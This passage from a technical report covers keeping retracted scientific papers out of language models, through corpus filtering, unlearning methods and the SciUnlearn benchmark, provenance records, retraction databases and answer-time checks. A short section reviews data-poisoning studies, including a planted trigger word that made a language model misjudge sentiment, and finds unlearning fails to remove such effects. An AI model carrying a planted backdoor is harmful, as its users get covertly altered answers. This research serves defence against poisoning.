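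If only screening has flagged a paper, the developer has no retraction notice to add to it. The developer can drop the paper or leave it unlabelled, but shouldn't label it as suspected fraud, because many of the flags are wrong and a model could repeat the label to users.

### A worked pass over 1,000 flagged papers

Suppose a title search of peS2o flags 1,000 papers as retracted. At the precision Gracia measured, 967 of the matches would be correct. The developer would look up the other 33 by DOI, since some may be other versions of the same work.

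Next, the developer sorts the 967 papers by reason, using the shares Gracia found in peS2o. Many real notices give several reasons, but for simplicity this example assigns one to each paper and puts the remaining 6% under "other".

| Reason | Papers | Action |
|---|---:|---|
| Errors or unreliable results | 261 | Replace, unless the error affects only one part |
| Paper mill or manipulated peer review | 213 | Replace |
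| Duplicated or manipulated images | 164 | Replace |
| Plagiarism | 106 | Search for the original |
| Duplicate publication | 97 | Search for the first version |
| Falsified or fabricated data | 68 | Replace |
| Other | 58 | Read the notice and decide |

At most 706 papers need a replacement notice. *Retractions Revisited* had the notice text for only about 39% of its retracted papers. At that rate, the developer would have notices for about 270 of the 706 and would have to use the date and reason in the Retraction Watch Database to write a short statement for each of the other 430 or so. This is worth doing because peS2o doesn't mention the retraction for about 79% of such papers.

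The developer might then write explanations for the 35 most cited papers, or 5% of the 706. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, the range in which false claims took hold went up to 10,000 documents. Using 10,000 documents per paper would produce 350,000 documents, or 175 million tokens, for about $700 at their prices. Covering all 706 papers would cost only about $14,000, but it would add 3.5 billion tokens and require a specialist to check 706 explanations.

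Even then, most of the works that cite these papers remain in the training data. Papers in Gracia's sample averaged 4.0 to 5.6 late citations each. At that rate, the 967 papers would have between 3,900 and 5,400 late citations, plus all the earlier ones. The developer would have to search for the retracted claims themselves to find the citing works that repeat them.

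## Unlearning retracted claims after training

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer produces chosen content, without retraining it from scratch. It could help when a journal retracts a paper after the training cutoff, since filtering the corpus can't change a model that is already trained. Only one study seems to have tried it on retracted papers, and none of the settings it tested removed the claims across different wordings without damaging other knowledge.

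### Retraining without the papers

The reference standard for unlearning is to delete the papers from the corpus and train the model again. The new model contains nothing learned from the deleted papers, but retraining is expensive even for a small model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the final training runs for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct took about 250,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), or about $500,000 at the price of $2 an hour used in *Olmo 3*. *Olmo 3* puts the cost of the 32-billion-parameter Think model at $2.75 million. Experiments and failed runs took up 82% of the computing for the whole Olmo 3 family, but a developer who only removes some papers wouldn't have to repeat them.

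Journals publish new retractions all the time, so nobody will retrain a model for each one. Unlearning takes far less computing power. Paul and colleagues used a single GPU for their study on retracted papers. A developer could leave newly retracted papers out of the next model's training data and consider unlearning only for claims too dangerous to leave in the current model until then.

Retraining also removes only the data the developer has identified. In an early study, *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), researchers corrupted part of the training data, then retrained without a subset of the corrupted examples, which represented those a developer might find. When 1% of the data was corrupted, removing 80% of the corrupted examples was not enough to undo the harm. An incomplete list can still help, since one unlearning method removed the effect of a planted trigger when given only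 10% of the corrupted examples. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out that a retrained model is no longer the gold standard when undetected bad data remain in the corpus.

Retraining a model without a retracted paper removes that document from its training data, but the developer usually wants the model to stop repeating the paper's claim. The model can still learn the claim from works that cite the paper, which normally stay in the corpus.

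### How approximate unlearning works

Approximate unlearning continues training for a short time on a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. Both usually consist of questions with answers. Training tries to make this total as small as possible:

average of log p over the forget set + λ × average of −log p over the retain set,

where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded answer and λ sets the importance of the retain set. The first term gets smaller as the model becomes less likely to give the forget-set answers. The second is the ordinary training penalty, which gets smaller as the model becomes more likely to give the retain-set answers.

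Gradient difference is the most direct way to do this. The gradient of a penalty is the direction in which a change to the weights raises the penalty fastest. Each training step moves the weights along the gradient for the forget set and against the gradient for the retain set:

new weights = old weights + η × w_f × (gradient of the forget penalty) − η × w_r × (gradient of the retain penalty),

where η is the step size and w_f and w_r are the weights given to the two sets.

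The forget term has no lower limit, because log p keeps falling as p approaches zero. It is about −0.7 when p is 0.5 and −6.9 when p is 0.001. Training can therefore keep lowering an answer's probability long after the model has stopped giving it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that using the forget term alone quickly destroyed a model's general performance and made it write gibberish.

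They proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to fix this. For each forget-set answer, the loss is

(2 ÷ β) × log(1 + (p ÷ p₀)^β),

where p₀ is the probability the original model gave to the answer and β is a setting chosen by the developer. The loss approaches zero as p does, and can't go below it. Writing r for p ÷ p₀, the strength of the push against an answer, relative to the plain forget term, is

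2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β).

This equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the model forgets. With β = 0.3, the value Paul and colleagues used, it is 0.67 when the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value and 0.40 at a hundredth. Developers usually add a retain term to NPO as well.

Zhang and colleagues tested negative preference optimization (NPO) on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors. NPO gave reasonable results even when the model had to forget half of the data, while older methods worked poorly when it had to forget a tenth. TOFU is probably an easier case than retracted science, because the model learns the biographies in a short round of fine-tuning and no other document repeats them.

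A developer can also train the model to replace the unwanted answer with a different one. *ReLearn* (2025) compared this approach with NPO plus a retain term on Llama-2-7b-chat. On TOFU, training on replacement answers scored 0.81 for forgetting and 0.98 for retention. NPO scored higher on forgetting (1.00) but much lower on retention (0.54).

### Editing a single stored fact

Fact editing calculates a change to a small part of the weights directly, with little or no further training. Inside the model, a list of numbers k represents the subject of a sentence. One layer multiplies k by a matrix W, and the result carries information about that subject to later layers. To change the information, the editor chooses a new result v* and replaces W with

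W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives v*, while any input at right angles to k gives the same result as before. Practical methods refine this formula, partly because the representations of related subjects are not at right angles, so editing one subject can disturb the others.

Unlearning only has to make a model less likely to give an answer. Editing the model requires a replacement answer, and retraction notices seldom contain a corrected finding.

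Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, use an edit of this type to redirect a whole concept. In their example, the model treats "Stephen King" as "Donald Trump" and answers questions about the novelist with facts about the politician. The edit takes seconds and suits a developer who wants to remove everything a model has learned about one person. It works poorly for a retracted claim, because redirecting "TIGIT" would also remove everything true that the model had learned about the receptor. Bixonimania, the invented eyelid condition, has no true medical facts to lose, but a model that treated it as conjunctivitis would describe it as a real disease.

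### SciUnlearn, a test on retracted papers

In August 2026, Paul and colleagues released SciUnlearn, a benchmark for unlearning scientific claims. One part covers 141 claims that OpenAI's GPT-5 extracted from 91 retracted papers in Dolma. Two other parts cover ordinary papers in computer science and medicine.

For each claim, GPT-5 wrote two questions in each of four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and assertion and reason. Answering the last kind requires judging whether two statements are true and whether one explains the other. The researchers divided the questions into two sets with different wording. They trained a model to forget the answers in one set and tested it on both. A model that had forgotten the claim itself should fail on both sets.

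They did this with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also tested the models on claims from papers that the retracted papers cite, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. These are the results for the retracted papers, as percentages of answers that exactly matched the expected one, before and after unlearning:

| Model and method | Set used for training | Trained questions | Reworded questions | Claims in cited papers | MMLU |
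|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo, gradient difference | 1 | 88 → 45 | 85 → 78 | 87 → 86 | 59 → 59 |
| OLMo, gradient difference | 2 | 85 → 44 | 88 → 55 | 87 → 68 | 59 → 56 |
| OLMo, NPO with retain term | 1 | 88 → 63 | 85 → 75 | 87 → 69 | 59 → 55 |
| OLMo, NPO with retain term | 2 | 85 → 83 | 88 → 86 | 87 → 87 | 59 → 58 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 1 | 85 → 68 | 76 → 75 | 84 → 85 | 65 → 65 |
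| Llama, gradient difference | 2 | 76 → 59 | 85 → 80 | 84 → 87 | 65 → 63 |
| Llama, NPO with retain term | 1 | 85 → 33 | 76 → 13 | 84 → 66 | 65 → 51 |
| Llama, NPO with retain term | 2 | 76 → 2 | 85 → 44 | 84 → 81 | 65 → 56 |

In the top row, gradient difference roughly halved OLMo's score on the questions it trained on, from 88% to 45%. The score on the reworded questions fell only from 85% to 78%, though it should have fallen by a similar amount if gradient difference had removed the claims. Related claims and general knowledge hardly changed. A developer who tested only the trained questions would have thought the unlearning had gone well.

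The gap between the trained and reworded questions is larger after accounting for guessing. In the computer science part, each set contains 138 multiple-choice, 101 true-false, 127 fill-in and 170 assertion-reason questions. If multiple-choice and assertion-reason questions have four options and the others have two, guessing would get about 36% right. If the questions on retracted papers have a similar mix, OLMo's score fell 83% of the way to the guessing rate on the trained questions, but only 13% of the way on the reworded ones.

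### Whether the models only suppressed the wording

Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly suppress answers to the particular questions used in training and leave the claim itself in place. The top row and both rows for Llama with gradient difference support this. The results for Llama with NPO do not, and they show that forgetting can spread to other wordings. After training on set 1, its score on the reworded questions fell from 76% to 13%, an even bigger drop than on the questions it had trained on.

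The model's MMLU score fell from 65% to 51%. Since guessing alone scores 25%, the model lost about a third of its measured general knowledge. Its score on claims in cited papers also fell, from 84% to 66%, so some of the "forgetting" is probably general damage. General damage is a weaker explanation for the bottom row, where the score on reworded questions fell from 85% to 44% but the score on claims in cited papers fell by only three points. The Llama results for medical papers follow the same pattern as the results for retracted papers. In computer science, however, the same method left Llama's answers to the reworded questions intact.

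The lowest scores, Llama's 13% and 2%, are worse than guessing. A model that had never seen the claims would get about 36% right by guessing, or more if it could work out some of the answers. Unless many of Llama's answers were unusable text, it must have been avoiding the right answers, which requires some information about what they are. Such a model might tell a user that a retracted finding is false when nobody has shown that it is.

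The true-false questions, by contrast, may make the forgetting look more superficial than it was. In the computer science part, after OLMo trained on set 1 with gradient difference, it got 68 of the 101 true-false questions in that set wrong and none of the 101 in set 2. A model that had only learned to answer "false" more often would produce the same result if the researchers put most of the true statements in set 1 and most of the false ones in set 2. The paper's sample claim has one true-false question whose answer is "true" and one whose answer is "false". In all three of the failed true-false questions that the paper prints, a model answered "false" to a true statement.

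The conclusion fits gradient difference well but is too broad for NPO. A safer reading is that none of the eight settings produced forgetting that both carried over to new wordings and left other knowledge intact.

Highly cited papers may be the hardest to unlearn, which would make unlearning least effective on the retracted papers that matter most. In the computer science part, papers whose claims the models got wrong in both question sets tended to have fewer citations than papers they got wrong only in the set used for training. Paul and colleagues suggest that the literature repeats a highly cited claim so often that a small change to the weights can't remove it.

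### Limits of the SciUnlearn results

The researchers kept only questions that OLMo could already answer. That makes sense for a test of forgetting, but the high starting scores therefore don't measure how often models repeat retracted claims in general.

It's also uncertain whether the models were trained on these papers. The benchmark's papers come from Dolma, but *Olmo 3* replaced Dolma's academic papers with newly crawled PDFs. Some of the 91 papers may be in both collections. Meta has not published Llama's training corpus. To check whether OLMo had been trained on the papers, Paul and colleagues compared its average penalty on benchmark questions (0.24) with its penalty on 97 questions from papers published in 2025 (3.88). However, the benchmark questions had already been filtered for ones that OLMo answered correctly, and the paper mentions no such filter for the other 97. The benchmark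 penalty could therefore be low because the questions were easier, not because OLMo had been trained on the papers.

One sample claim, from a computer science paper, is that fine-tuning a multilingual model on English job titles improves its results in English and worsens them in other languages. A model could guess this without having read the paper. Measuring how much of the remaining score comes from reasoning would require retraining a model without the papers, which Paul and colleagues did not do.

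The scores on related claims may also be too high. The researchers seem to have used the same retain questions for training and testing, and Llama's score on background facts from the retracted papers rose from 93% to as high as 97% during unlearning, apparently because it had trained on those questions. According to the paper's text, the researchers adjusted all the weights for the retracted papers, but according to the table's caption they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, so anyone repeating the test would need to find out which is right.

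Finally, both models are small. Unlearning might be harder in larger models, because they learn more from rarely repeated text. Larger models might also separate one claim from another more cleanly. Nobody has tested either possibility on retracted papers.

### Evidence from other question formats

Ye and colleagues found stronger evidence that forgetting depends on the form of the question. They took a model that had learned a lot about 200 famous people during its original training and trained it to refuse questions about each one. The probability of the correct answer fell by 58% for ordinary questions, 34% for fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% for multiple choice.

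Suppose a model is trained to forget that King was born in 1947. The training makes it less likely to write "1947", but in a multiple-choice question it only has to write "A", which the training did not discourage. Plain gradient ascent, which uses only the forget term, showed a similar gap, with drops of 49% for fill-in-the-blank questions and 20% for multiple choice.

The question format also affects the results when the target is misinformation. *OFFSIDE* (2025) tested five unlearning methods on false claims learned by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text. The model's accuracy on classification questions about the false claims was 59.7% before unlearning and between 57.5% and 64.7% afterwards, so the methods had almost no effect by that measure. For written answers, one method lowered a factuality score for the same claims from 8.36 to 4.55.

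### Unlearning poisoned data

Data poisoning experiments provide a cleaner test of unlearning than retracted papers do, because the researchers know exactly which examples they planted. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods, giving each one every poisoned example to remove. No method removed the effects of all the attacks, which targeted image classifiers and language models. One attack made a language model misjudge the sentiment of texts containing a chosen word, such as "Disney". How well a method worked depended on the task and the type of attack, and the researchers concluded that these methods offered little benefit over retraining.

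*MUBox* (2025) also found mixed results when it tested unlearning on image classifiers that had learned either wrong labels or a hidden trigger. Success varied significantly with the attack and its setting. Wrong labels resemble retracted findings more closely than hidden triggers do, because they teach the model a false answer to an ordinary question.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training models on plausible false claims, each paired with the true version. When at least half of the training items were false, more than 55% of the models' answers switched from the true version to the false one. Patching, a technique that intervenes on a model's internal activity, reversed at most 56.8% of these switches. The false claims directly contradicted facts the models had already learned and made up far more of the text than retracted papers do, so the share that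 switched is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary corpus. Still, the experiment suggests that a model that has absorbed a false claim may not retain an intact true version for unlearning to recover.

### Forgotten content that returns

Unlearned content often comes back with further training. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), the Yi-6B model's score on the forgotten material fell from 78.9 to 0, but a short round of relearning brought it back to 78.2. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that models quickly recovered forgotten material when fine-tuned on it. The paper's own method, DareU, resisted this recovery better, though not as well as retraining.

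Deliberate relearning matters less for retracted claims than for dangerous or private information, because someone who fine-tunes a model on a retracted paper can expect it to learn the claim. The bigger concern for a developer is that ordinary updates could bring a claim back. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) reports that an attempt to make a model forget a set of news articles also damaged its ability to answer questions. When the researchers tried to repair that ability by training the model on general instructions unlikely to overlap with the articles, its MMLU score recovered, but so did its knowledge of the news. Łucki et al. (2025), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that fine-tuning on just ten unrelated examples could restore most of the capabilities that one leading method had supposedly removed.

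Later training can restore unlearned information, and the form of the new text seems to matter more than its subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), forgotten information returned after training on sentences with the same structure about different people or things, but not after training on text about the same people or things in a different format. A developer who uses short science questions to unlearn retracted claims could therefore accidentally restore them by later training the model on short questions about sound science.

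Some unlearned content can be recovered without further training. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes doing this by emphasising key words in the prompt, which recovered an average of 31% to 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge across six unlearning methods. Users who ask about a retracted paper will often name its subject several times, which may have a similar effect.

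### Acceptance checks

Before releasing an unlearned model, a developer should compare it with the original on at least four measures. The limits below are judgements, and the developer should set them before running the tests.

| Check | What to test | Reason to reject the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | Every claim in formats and wordings absent from training, including open questions | The model still gives the retracted answer, or scores far below guessing |
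| Related true claims | Sound findings on the same gene, drug or method, none of them in the retain set | A fall of more than about 3 points |
| General ability | MMLU and the tasks that the model's users care about | A fall of more than about 1 point |
| Later fine-tuning | The first three checks again, after an ordinary update | The retracted answers return |

The reworded questions should also include the reverse of each claim, as in the test described earlier, to catch a model that has only learned to say no. They should ask about the paper's main result as a user would, because a model that fails an assertion-reason puzzle may still recommend the supplement.

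The useful measure is how far the score has moved towards guessing:

share forgotten = (score before − score after) ÷ (score before − score from guessing).

A value near 1 on the reworded questions is good, and a value well above 1 means the model is avoiding the answer. Even with a value near 1, the model may still differ slightly from one never trained on the data. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that unlearned models recognised slightly altered versions of forgotten examples more often than retrained models did.

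None of the eight SciUnlearn settings would pass even the first three checks. The settings that preserved related claims and general knowledge barely changed answers to the reworded questions, and those that changed these answers a lot did too much damage to other knowledge.

The fine-tuning check should use the developer's real update data, in the format that the next release will use. The developer has to repeat the check with every later update, since any of them could bring back the unlearned claims. Comparisons with the cost of retraining tend to omit this recurring expense.

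### Whether forgetting is the right goal

Even if unlearning worked perfectly, the model couldn't warn a user who has read the retracted paper and asks whether its finding is reliable. Dropping the paper before training has the same drawback.

The three open models that Thelwall questioned already missed most of the well-known retractions. Better unlearning methods would not fix this and could make it worse, because making a model forget a paper might also suppress what it had learned about the retraction.

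Forgetting makes more sense when users ask about a subject without mentioning the paper. Someone who asks how to lose weight needs advice that doesn't depend on a withdrawn study of green coffee, but doesn't need to hear about the study. Forgetting also avoids drawing attention to false claims that few users would otherwise encounter.

For a retracted paper that users are likely to know about, the developer should teach the model a replacement answer that mentions the retraction. The forget set would contain questions about the claim, each with an answer such as "A 2012 study reported this, but the journal retracted it because the data were unreliable." The retain set would contain related sound findings, so that the model doesn't learn to describe those as retracted too. *ReLearn* suggests that training on replacement answers damages other knowledge less than NPO does, though nobody seems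 to have tried it on retracted papers.

The replacement has to match the reason for the retraction. For a duplicate publication such as the soy-label study, the model's answer should mention the retraction without calling the result false. The acceptance checks then need one more question for each paper, a direct one about whether the user can rely on it, which a model would fail if it had only unlearned the paper.

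## Tracing sources and checking retraction status when a model answers

Journals keep retracting papers after a developer has released a model, and filtering and unlearning can't keep up. A tool that retrieves papers can catch these later retractions if it checks each paper's status when a user asks a question. To do this, it has to identify exactly which paper it has retrieved and look it up in a current list of retractions.

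### A provenance record for each document

A provenance record shows where a document came from, which version it is, and what has happened to it since. It needs at least the five fields below. The example uses the TIGIT paper that ChatGPT recommended, but the dates of collection and checking are invented.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identifier | The paper's DOI and PubMed number | Matching the document to a list of retractions |
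| Version | Publisher's PDF | Telling a journal article from a preprint or a corrected copy |
| Date collected | 10 March 2023 | Showing that this copy is older than the retraction |
| Retraction status | Retracted July 2024 for falsified data, according to the Retraction Watch Database | Deciding whether to drop, label or replace the paper |
| Date last checked | 1 December 2026 | Showing how out of date the status could be |

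A DOI works well as the identifier because Crossref never deletes one, even after a retraction. A preprint's record should also give the DOI of the journal version, so that a retraction by the journal changes the preprint's status too.

The status field should name its source, because lists of retractions often disagree. *Science has no Shepard's* (2026), a comparison of four such lists by the consultancy Tesseract Academy, recommends storing each status as a dated claim by a named source, in that source's original words. If a list turns out to contain errors, the developer can then find every document whose status came from it. When no list mentions a paper, the record should read "no notice found" rather than "sound", because the absence of a notice doesn't show that the paper is reliable.

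### Where retraction data comes from

Crossref distributes retraction data from publishers and from Retraction Watch. A developer can download the Retraction Watch spreadsheet and update it with a single command. Crossref's API, a service that answers queries from other software, returns both sets of data and marks each entry's source as "publisher" or "retraction-watch".

The entry is stored in the retraction notice's record and should point to the retracted paper. In a sample record that Crossref published, the publisher's entry points to the paper, but the Retraction Watch entry points to the notice. Software that relied on the Retraction Watch entry would flag the notice instead of the retracted paper.

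PubMed labels a retracted paper "Retracted Publication" and its notice "Retraction Notice", and links the two. According to the US National Library of Medicine's *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed*, PubMed treats a partial retraction, such as the withdrawal of one graph, as an erratum. A filter that removes only papers labeled "Retracted Publication" will therefore keep a partially retracted paper. PubMed's labels also don't distinguish misconduct from honest error, so a developer who wants to treat them differently needs the reasons in the Retraction Watch data.

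NISO recommends that publishers add "RETRACTED:" to the start of the title on the web page, in the PDF and in any citation that readers can download. The colon helps software avoid flagging an article with a title such as "Retracted Teeth" as retracted. NISO also recommends a watermark on the PDF and a running header with the date of retraction. The header may be more useful than the watermark for training data, because it is ordinary text that software can extract from each page.

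NISO also asks publishers to notify the databases that received the paper, and to consider notifying preprint servers and repositories. All of these recommendations are voluntary. Papers with an expression of concern generally don't get a new title or a watermark, so their text may give no sign of the problem.

### How much the sources disagree

In August 2026, Tesseract Academy compared Crossref's retraction entries with the Retraction Watch Database. Crossref listed 78,907 papers as retracted and Retraction Watch listed 60,247. The two lists had 58,449 papers in common, or 72% of the papers on either list.

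Crossref listed 97% of the papers in Retraction Watch, but Retraction Watch listed only 74% of those in Crossref. A developer who used Retraction Watch alone would miss 20,458 papers. Crossref may have imported some of its entries from Retraction Watch. If so, publishers' own reports overlap with the Retraction Watch list less than these percentages suggest.

Adding OpenAlex and Europe PMC, a biomedical archive, reduced the agreement to 19% of 137,243 items. This figure exaggerates the disagreement about papers because Europe PMC covers little outside the life sciences and OpenAlex wrongly marks about 95% of retraction notices as retracted research, which added about 40,000 notices to the total. A developer who used OpenAlex to remove retracted papers from a training corpus would also remove these notices, which a model could use to learn about the retractions.

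OpenAlex flags nearly all the retracted papers it contains. Tesseract Academy looked up 20,779 papers that are in both OpenAlex and the Retraction Watch list, and only 22 had no retraction flag. In Gracia's sample, OpenAlex had flagged 392 of 397.

Older comparisons also found large gaps. *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (2023) combined the retraction lists of Crossref, Retraction Watch and two subscription databases, Scopus and Web of Science. Only 3% of the 49,924 publications were on all four lists, partly because the databases cover different journals. Among the papers that each database contained, retraction flags were missing for 32% in Scopus, 7% in Crossref and 4% in Web of Science. The researchers checked 201 of the listed items by hand and found that only 57% were retracted papers, while 29% were retraction notices.

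*Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article* checked 150 retracted articles in several databases. PubMed labelled all 150 as retracted, Web of Science 59% of those it contained and Scopus 50%. PubMed's score may be inflated, because all 150 articles were in PubMed and the researchers may have chosen them from there.

A larger comparison, *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing*, covered 85,392 items in 11 databases. It found low agreement between the databases, even though it counted only the items each one contained.

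Sometimes a database marks a paper as retracted when it isn't. In *Retractions data update*, Portenoy (2024) told users that OpenAlex had wrongly marked about 2,300 works as retracted when they had only a correction or an expression of concern. OpenAlex has since fixed this. A University of Illinois dataset, *Dataset tracking DOIs marked as retracted in Crossref as of April 2023*, lists 208 items that Crossref no longer marked as retracted in July 2024. A developer who only adds retractions to a provenance record and never removes them would keep such errors.

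Software also misses a few retractions because their labels are misspelled. Tesseract Academy found "retration" and "retracion" among Crossref's status labels, although only 365 of 475,593 records had a label outside the official list. The title of one paper with a misspelled label begins with "RETRACTED", so software that checks both the label and the title would catch it.

A developer should therefore combine several lists, use PubMed's labels to remove the notices where possible, and check by hand any paper that appears on only one list.

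### A yearly update

Suppose that the lists gain 10,000 retractions in the year after a developer finishes a corpus, and that 8,500 of these papers were already in print when the developer collected it. If the corpus contains 32% of them, the share Gracia found in peS2o, the developer has to deal with

8,500 × 0.32 = 2,720 papers.

If each provenance record includes a DOI, software can find the retracted papers in minutes. If Crossref and Retraction Watch agree on 72% of them, the developer can accept the retraction status of about 1,970 papers automatically. Someone then has to open the publisher's page for each of the other 750 or so, which takes about 25 hours at two minutes per paper.

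The developer also looks for retracted papers that journals have since reinstated. Retraction Watch records 160 such cases. The developer then updates each paper's status and the date of the check. The developer can leave newly retracted papers out of the next model's training data and test whether the current model repeats their claims.

Between checks, retractions accumulate. If they arrive evenly, the average number that the developer has not yet noticed is

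retractions per year × years between checks ÷ 2.

That is 1,360 papers with a yearly check and about four with a daily one. A yearly check may be enough for a training corpus, which affects users only when the developer trains another model. A search index affects answers immediately, so it should be checked as often as Retraction Watch updates its data, which is every working day.

### Matching an answer to training text

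When a model states a retracted finding, the developer may want to know which training documents contained it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the full training data of the OLMo models for passages that match the model's answer word for word. For one model, that is 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens.

The search is fast because the software has sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. It can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, as someone does with a printed dictionary. About 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion positions.

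OLMoTrace first finds the longest matching passages in an answer, then keeps those made up of the rarest words. A 450-token answer yields at most 23 passages. For each one, the tool retrieves up to ten documents and ranks them by how closely their words match the question and the answer. The process takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

An OLMoTrace match proves that the wording is in the training data, but not that the model learned the claim from that document. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. OLMoTrace doesn't check retraction status, but if a matching document is a paper, the developer can look up its status in the provenance record.

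OLMoTrace can also miss a retracted paper. If more than ten documents contain a passage, it picks ten at random. If 500 documents contain the passage and one of them is a retracted paper, the tool has a 2% chance of showing that paper.

Paraphrasing is a bigger problem, since models usually restate findings in new words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method on a measure of how highly each tool ranked the true source. The new names had broken the matching text into short pieces that many documents shared.

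### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions address a different question, which is how the model's answer would change if a document had not been in the training data. They give an estimate without retraining the model:

change in the answer's penalty ≈ (1 ÷ n) × g_aᵀ H⁻¹ g_d,

where n is the number of training documents, g_a is the gradient of the penalty for the answer, g_d is the gradient for the document, and H describes how the average penalty over all the training documents curves around the trained weights. A large positive result means that removing the document would make the answer less likely.

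For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 quintillion entries, so practical methods use rough approximations. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) tested one called TrackStar on a model of that size. TrackStar was better than earlier methods of this kind at finding documents that affected the model's predictions. But BM25, an ordinary search formula based on shared words, was better than TrackStar at finding documents that stated the relevant fact.

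A document can affect a model's answer without containing the claim the answer makes. A sound paper about the receptor TIGIT might make a model more likely to repeat a false claim about TIGIT by teaching the model the vocabulary. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled test published in November, found that the documents with the highest estimated influence were relevant on average but didn't always contain the target fact.

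Researchers disagree about how well these methods work. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, a text-search method, beats them on some benchmarks and loses on others. A developer investigating a retracted claim should probably start with a text search, then use influence estimates to decide which results to study further. To confirm that a document caused the answer, the developer would have to retrain the model without it.

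### What the EU AI Act requires developers to disclose

Outsiders can't use any of these methods on a model whose training data is secret. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

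The European Commission's template requires developers to name the large public datasets they used. For text they scraped from the web themselves, they must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a lighter rule for smaller companies. They must also state whether they licensed data from publishers or other rights holders, but don't have to identify the works.

The summary doesn't list individual documents, so it wouldn't show whether a retracted paper was included, but it could still help an auditor. If a developer names a public corpus such as peS2o, anyone can search it for retracted papers. If the summary lists only the domain of a journal or an archive, the auditor learns that the developer collected papers there, but not which papers or which versions, and licensed journal archives are the hardest to check.

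The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request. The documentation must cover where the data came from and how the developer filtered it and tried to detect unsuitable sources. The AI Office could therefore ask whether a developer checks for retractions, although the Act doesn't specifically require developers to do so.

### Checking each source at answer time

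Retraction checks are much easier for a tool that retrieves papers and cites them. A basic version has four steps:

1. Match each retrieved document to a DOI, using its title and authors if the copy has no identifier.
2. Look up the DOI in a local copy of the combined retraction lists.
3. Exclude the paper, or put its retraction status next to the text that the model will read.
4. Look up every reference in the finished answer, because the model may have added some from its weights.

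The best choice in the third step depends on the question. If a user asks for an overview of research on soy labels, the tool can leave out a retracted study. If the user asks about that study by name, the tool should keep it and show the retraction so the model can warn the user.

Models can use such a label well, as the larger ones did in Gracia's test with EU law. But their task in that test was to choose between two versions, and a model may be less reliable when it has to give a warning without being asked.

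### What research tools do about retractions

In 2025, MIT Technology Review asked the developers of four research tools how they handle retracted papers. Of the four, Consensus had made the clearest change to its system. Its co-founder, Christian Salem, said that "until recently, we didn't have great retraction data in our search engine." The company had begun to combine data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch.

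Only the magazine's own test clearly compares Consensus before and after the change. Consensus cited 18 retracted papers in June 2025 and five in August. Answers vary from run to run, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Labenbacher and colleagues tested the July version of Consensus, but they don't report whether it had the new data. No later test of Consensus seems to have appeared.

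Elicit said that it removes papers that OpenAlex flags as retracted and was still adding other sources of retraction data. But it had cited five retracted papers in the magazine's June test. OpenAlex misses few retractions, so Elicit more likely introduced the filter after the test, used an old copy of the OpenAlex data or had copies of the papers under other identifiers.

The other two developers, Ai2 and Perplexity, described no such check. Perplexity said only that it does not claim to be 100% accurate. These statements are more than a year old, so the tools may have changed.

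Labenbacher and colleagues also tried OpenEvidence, a search tool for health professionals, on some of the retracted papers in their study. It did well in topic overviews but poorly at identifying retracted papers when asked directly. A tool that deletes retracted papers from its index would produce this pattern, but the researchers could not determine the cause.

### How answer-time checks fail

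**The index is out of date.** Tay told MIT Technology Review that most academic search engines don't check retraction data in real time. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that research tools did badly in their test partly because some rely on fixed databases that developers don't regularly check against PubMed or similar sources.

A daily update won't help if the list is missing a retraction. *Retracted articles* (2026), a discussion on the forum of the reference manager Zotero, describes a paper that its publisher marked as retracted in Crossref on 1 December 2025. About four months later, Zotero still showed no warning. The user who reported this suspected that Zotero checks only the Retraction Watch Database.

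A retrieved copy of a retracted paper may not carry a retraction notice. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* cites a study that found watermarks on only 39% of retracted papers in emergency medicine. A tool that searches the text for the word "retracted" would miss many of the others. Looking up the DOI works for the publisher's version, but an author's copy on a university website may not have a DOI. If the tool can match 80% of its retrieved copies to a DOI, and its list includes 97% of retractions, it will flag about 78% of the retracted papers it retrieves.

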